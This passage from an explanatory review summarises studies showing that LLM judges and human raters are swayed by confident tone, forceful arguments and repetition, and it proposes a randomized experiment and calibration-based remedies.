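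### When a model is the judge

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests whether tone affects how models mark other models' answers, by adding words of certainty or doubt without changing the answers' content. Five models judged whether trivia answers were right, with a correct answer supplied for comparison. The table shows how two of them judged answers written by GPT-4. The values of d′ (discernment) come from applying the signal detection formula to the percentages in the table.

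| Judge and wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain | 95% | 53% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, certain | 90% | 38% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, hedged | 48% | 13% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, plain | 95% | 32% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, certain | 94% | 26% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, hedged | 92% | 24% | 2.1 |

Hedging made the smaller model reject about half of the right answers, even though it had the correct answers for comparison. It made the larger model only slightly less likely to accept answers, whether they were right or wrong, and didn't change how well the model told them apart (d′). Words of certainty didn't raise acceptance, which matches what Zhou and colleagues found when they tested a reward model.

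Human judges in the same study went by whether the answers were correct and showed no such bias. That seems to conflict with Hosking and colleagues' results. Tone probably matters most when checking takes effort, which could explain the difference, since Hosking's crowdworkers had to look facts up while the trivia judges were given the answers.

The bias can change which model appears better. When the researchers added hedges to a stronger model's answers, the judges switched more than 30% of their preferences to a weaker model. A developer who relied on such judges would have a reason to train its model not to hedge.

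Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave five open models a harder test. One copy of a model neutrally explained the right answer to a question, a second argued forcefully and emotionally for a wrong answer, and a third judged which was correct. The judges sometimes chose the wrong answer, often with high confidence.

Agarwal and Khanna gave confident mistakes more weight by dividing the judge's total confidence on the questions it got wrong by its total confidence on all questions. A judge that gets 3 out of 10 questions wrong with a confidence of 0.9 on each, and the other 7 right with a confidence of 0.6, scores 2.7 ÷ 6.9, or 39%, while its plain error rate is 30%. For most of the models, this score was lowest when arguments were limited to about 90 to 120 words.

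The experiment can't show that forceful language caused the mistakes, because the false answer was always the forceful one. The judges might have chosen some of the same falsehoods if both sides had been neutral. Isolating the effect of forceful language would require neutral arguments for false answers and forceful arguments for true ones.

### Repetition and AI judges

Models can also rate a claim as truer after seeing it several times. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes an early test in which Griffin and colleagues (2023) adapted the 1977 experiment for OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Repetition raised the model's truth ratings but not its ratings of how interesting, important or positive the statements were, so it seemed to have something like the human illusory truth effect rather than a general tendency to rate familiar statements more highly.

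Bouleimen and colleagues tested four newer models in a simulated social media feed. They showed each model five pages of four posts, with one statement repeated on every page. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 in the same conversation. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings of 100 statements. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

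| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma showed a clear illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Repetition raised all of Qwen's ratings, especially for importance. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. Repetition had no detectable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and lowered its ratings of how interesting the statements were.

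The difference between Gemma and Qwen matters little to someone using a model to check facts, because both rated a repeated statement about one point truer, whatever happened to the other ratings. In the immediate test by Henderson, Simons and Barr, people rated repeated statements 0.68 points truer, though they had seen each one only once before.

Repetition also brought the ratings of plausible and implausible statements closer together. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line to one set of Gemma's ratings. On that line, a statement rated 2 when new would rise to about 3.6 with repetition, and one rated 6 would rise to only about 6.1, so the gap would shrink from 4 points to about 2.5. High ratings have less room to rise, but leaving out statements rated above 6 barely changed the result. If a model's initial ratings are better than chance, this effect would make it worse at telling true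 statements from false ones.

The other posts in the feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements did. Therefore, a model's result in one setting may not carry over to another. All four models were small, so larger ones could behave differently.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models yes-or-no questions and then argued for the wrong answer up to four times, using repetition, logic, claims of credibility or emotion. GPT-4o-mini kept its right answer on 84% of general-knowledge questions but only 43% of medical ones. Llama 3.2 3B did so on 4% and 1.5%, respectively. Larger models weren't always more resistant. Qwen 2.5 7B kept its right answers more often on average than the version with ten times as many parameters. These figures average the four kinds of appeal, so they don't show how much repetition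 contributed.

### What might help

Asking people to judge accuracy when they first see a claim reduces the effect of repetition for a day or two. Having raters check for errors before they score an answer could help in a similar way. Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores tracked errors more closely when raters had first gone through a checklist of possible errors, though part of that link may exist only because the same person gave both ratings. Even with a checklist, the crowdworkers missed most of the false statements in authoritative answers.

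Before several raters discuss an answer, each can record a private judgment. This preserves the view of someone who has spotted an error but isn't sure enough to speak up. The discussion can still go wrong, as it sometimes did for Koriat's students, who also answered alone first. A developer would do better to keep the private judgments and look into disagreements than to use only the group's final verdict.

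Feedback about past accuracy has better support, although an AI's early overconfidence can continue to harm people's choices. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game, choosing each time whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up, and gave them feedback after each round. When the AI sounded sure only when it was right, people made the correct choice 97% of the time. In another version, it also gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and people chose correctly only 86% of the time even in rounds where its confidence matched its accuracy. When the AI was too hesitant about five right answers, people chose correctly in 98% of the rounds where its confidence matched its accuracy. Each version had 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth, so the true success rates may be lower.

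A developer could give raters similar feedback by mixing in answers already known to be right or wrong. But reliable answers are hardest to get for the difficult questions on which raters most need help.

Another remedy is to match answers for length and tone before anyone rates them. If every answer to a question is about 100 words long and equally plain, raters can't reward one for sounding more confident. But this also removes useful hedges. Training a chatbot only on such ratings wouldn't teach it to warn users when it is guessing, so the developer would need to reward accurate expressions of doubt separately.

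One way to encourage a model to report its confidence accurately is to have it state a probability and penalize it by the squared difference between that probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it says 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it says 100%, the average is 0.30, and if it says 50%, it is 0.25. The average penalty is lowest when the model states its actual chance of being right.

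Such training could build on an ability that larger models already seem to have. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that they can judge fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The trivia game suggests that people would benefit, since they made good use of an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy.

Huang and colleagues found that, without the training, asking a model to state its confidence lowered its resistance to false arguments in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. They had expected it to make models firmer, as expressing an attitude can do for people. They suggest that a model's stated confidence may be only loosely connected to whatever keeps its answers stable.

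Directly instructing models to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments worked better. This raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance from 60% to 95% on a set of questions where models had earlier abandoned correct answers. Training on examples of such failures raised it to 99%. For Llama 3.3 70B, however, the instruction raised resistance from 13% to only 39%, and the training raised it to only 14%. Every argument in these tests was for a wrong answer, so a model could score 100% by never changing its answer, even though a useful judge must also be able to accept corrections.

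### A test that separates the cues from the argument

None of these studies varies truth, confidence and repetition independently with the same arguments. A single experiment could do so for both people and models.

The researcher would choose 200 questions with two possible answers, such as whether the capybara is a rodent or a marsupial. For each question, she would write an argument for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, equal in length and similar in style. She would write a hedged and a confident version of each argument, changing only a few words, such as "I'm not sure, but" to "I'm certain that".

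Participants would first sort some of the bare claims by subject, without judging whether they were true. Later they would read one argument per question and say whether they accepted its answer. For each participant and question, a computer would randomly choose whether the argument supported the right answer, whether it was hedged or certain, and whether its claim had appeared in the sorting task. Every argument would then appear about equally often with each combination of cues, so a difference between the combinations couldn't come from some arguments being better than others.

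The results could go into one equation:

z(share who accept) = a + bT + cC + rR + mTC + nTR

T is ½ for a true answer and −½ for a false one. C is 1 for the certain version and 0 for the hedged one, and R is 1 if the claim appeared earlier and 0 if it didn't. The number b is the truth advantage when neither cue is present, c is the effect of sounding certain, and r is the effect of repetition. If m is zero, certainty helps true and false answers equally, and if n is zero, repetition does too.

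The table shows what would happen if b were 0.6, c were 0.4, r were 0.3 and the other numbers were zero.

| | True answer accepted | False answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged, new | 62% | 38% |
| Certain, new | 76% | 54% |
| Hedged, repeated | 73% | 50% |
| Certain, repeated | 84% | 66% |

When a true answer and a false one use the same cues, people still accept the true one much more often. But they would accept the false answer slightly more often than the true one if the false answer was repeated and stated with certainty while the true one was new and hedged.

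Some participants should see the answers without any arguments, to show how much of b the arguments added.

Finding out whether a cue favours the truth takes more data than finding out whether it affects acceptance at all. With 4,000 judgments and acceptance near 50%, the 95% interval for the average effect of certainty would extend about 3 percentage points either side of the estimate. The interval for the difference between its effects on true and false answers would extend about 6 points either side, and narrowing that to 3 would take four times as many judgments. The real intervals would be somewhat wider, because judgments by the same person or about the same question tend to be similar.

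The same materials would work for AI judges, with a new conversation for each trial so that earlier trials don't affect the answer. Repeating a trial would add little, since Bouleimen and colleagues got practically identical ratings when they repeated theirs. The researcher would need more questions and more varied surrounding text. If the judge compares two arguments, their order should also be random. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the order of the options determined between 30% and 66% of three models' choices on one set of comparisons, and telling the models to avoid such biases hardly helped.

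The design can also test remedies. During the sorting task, half of the participants could rate each claim's accuracy instead of its subject. If that lowered r but left n at zero, the remedy would have weakened the effect of repetition without making people better at telling true answers from false ones.
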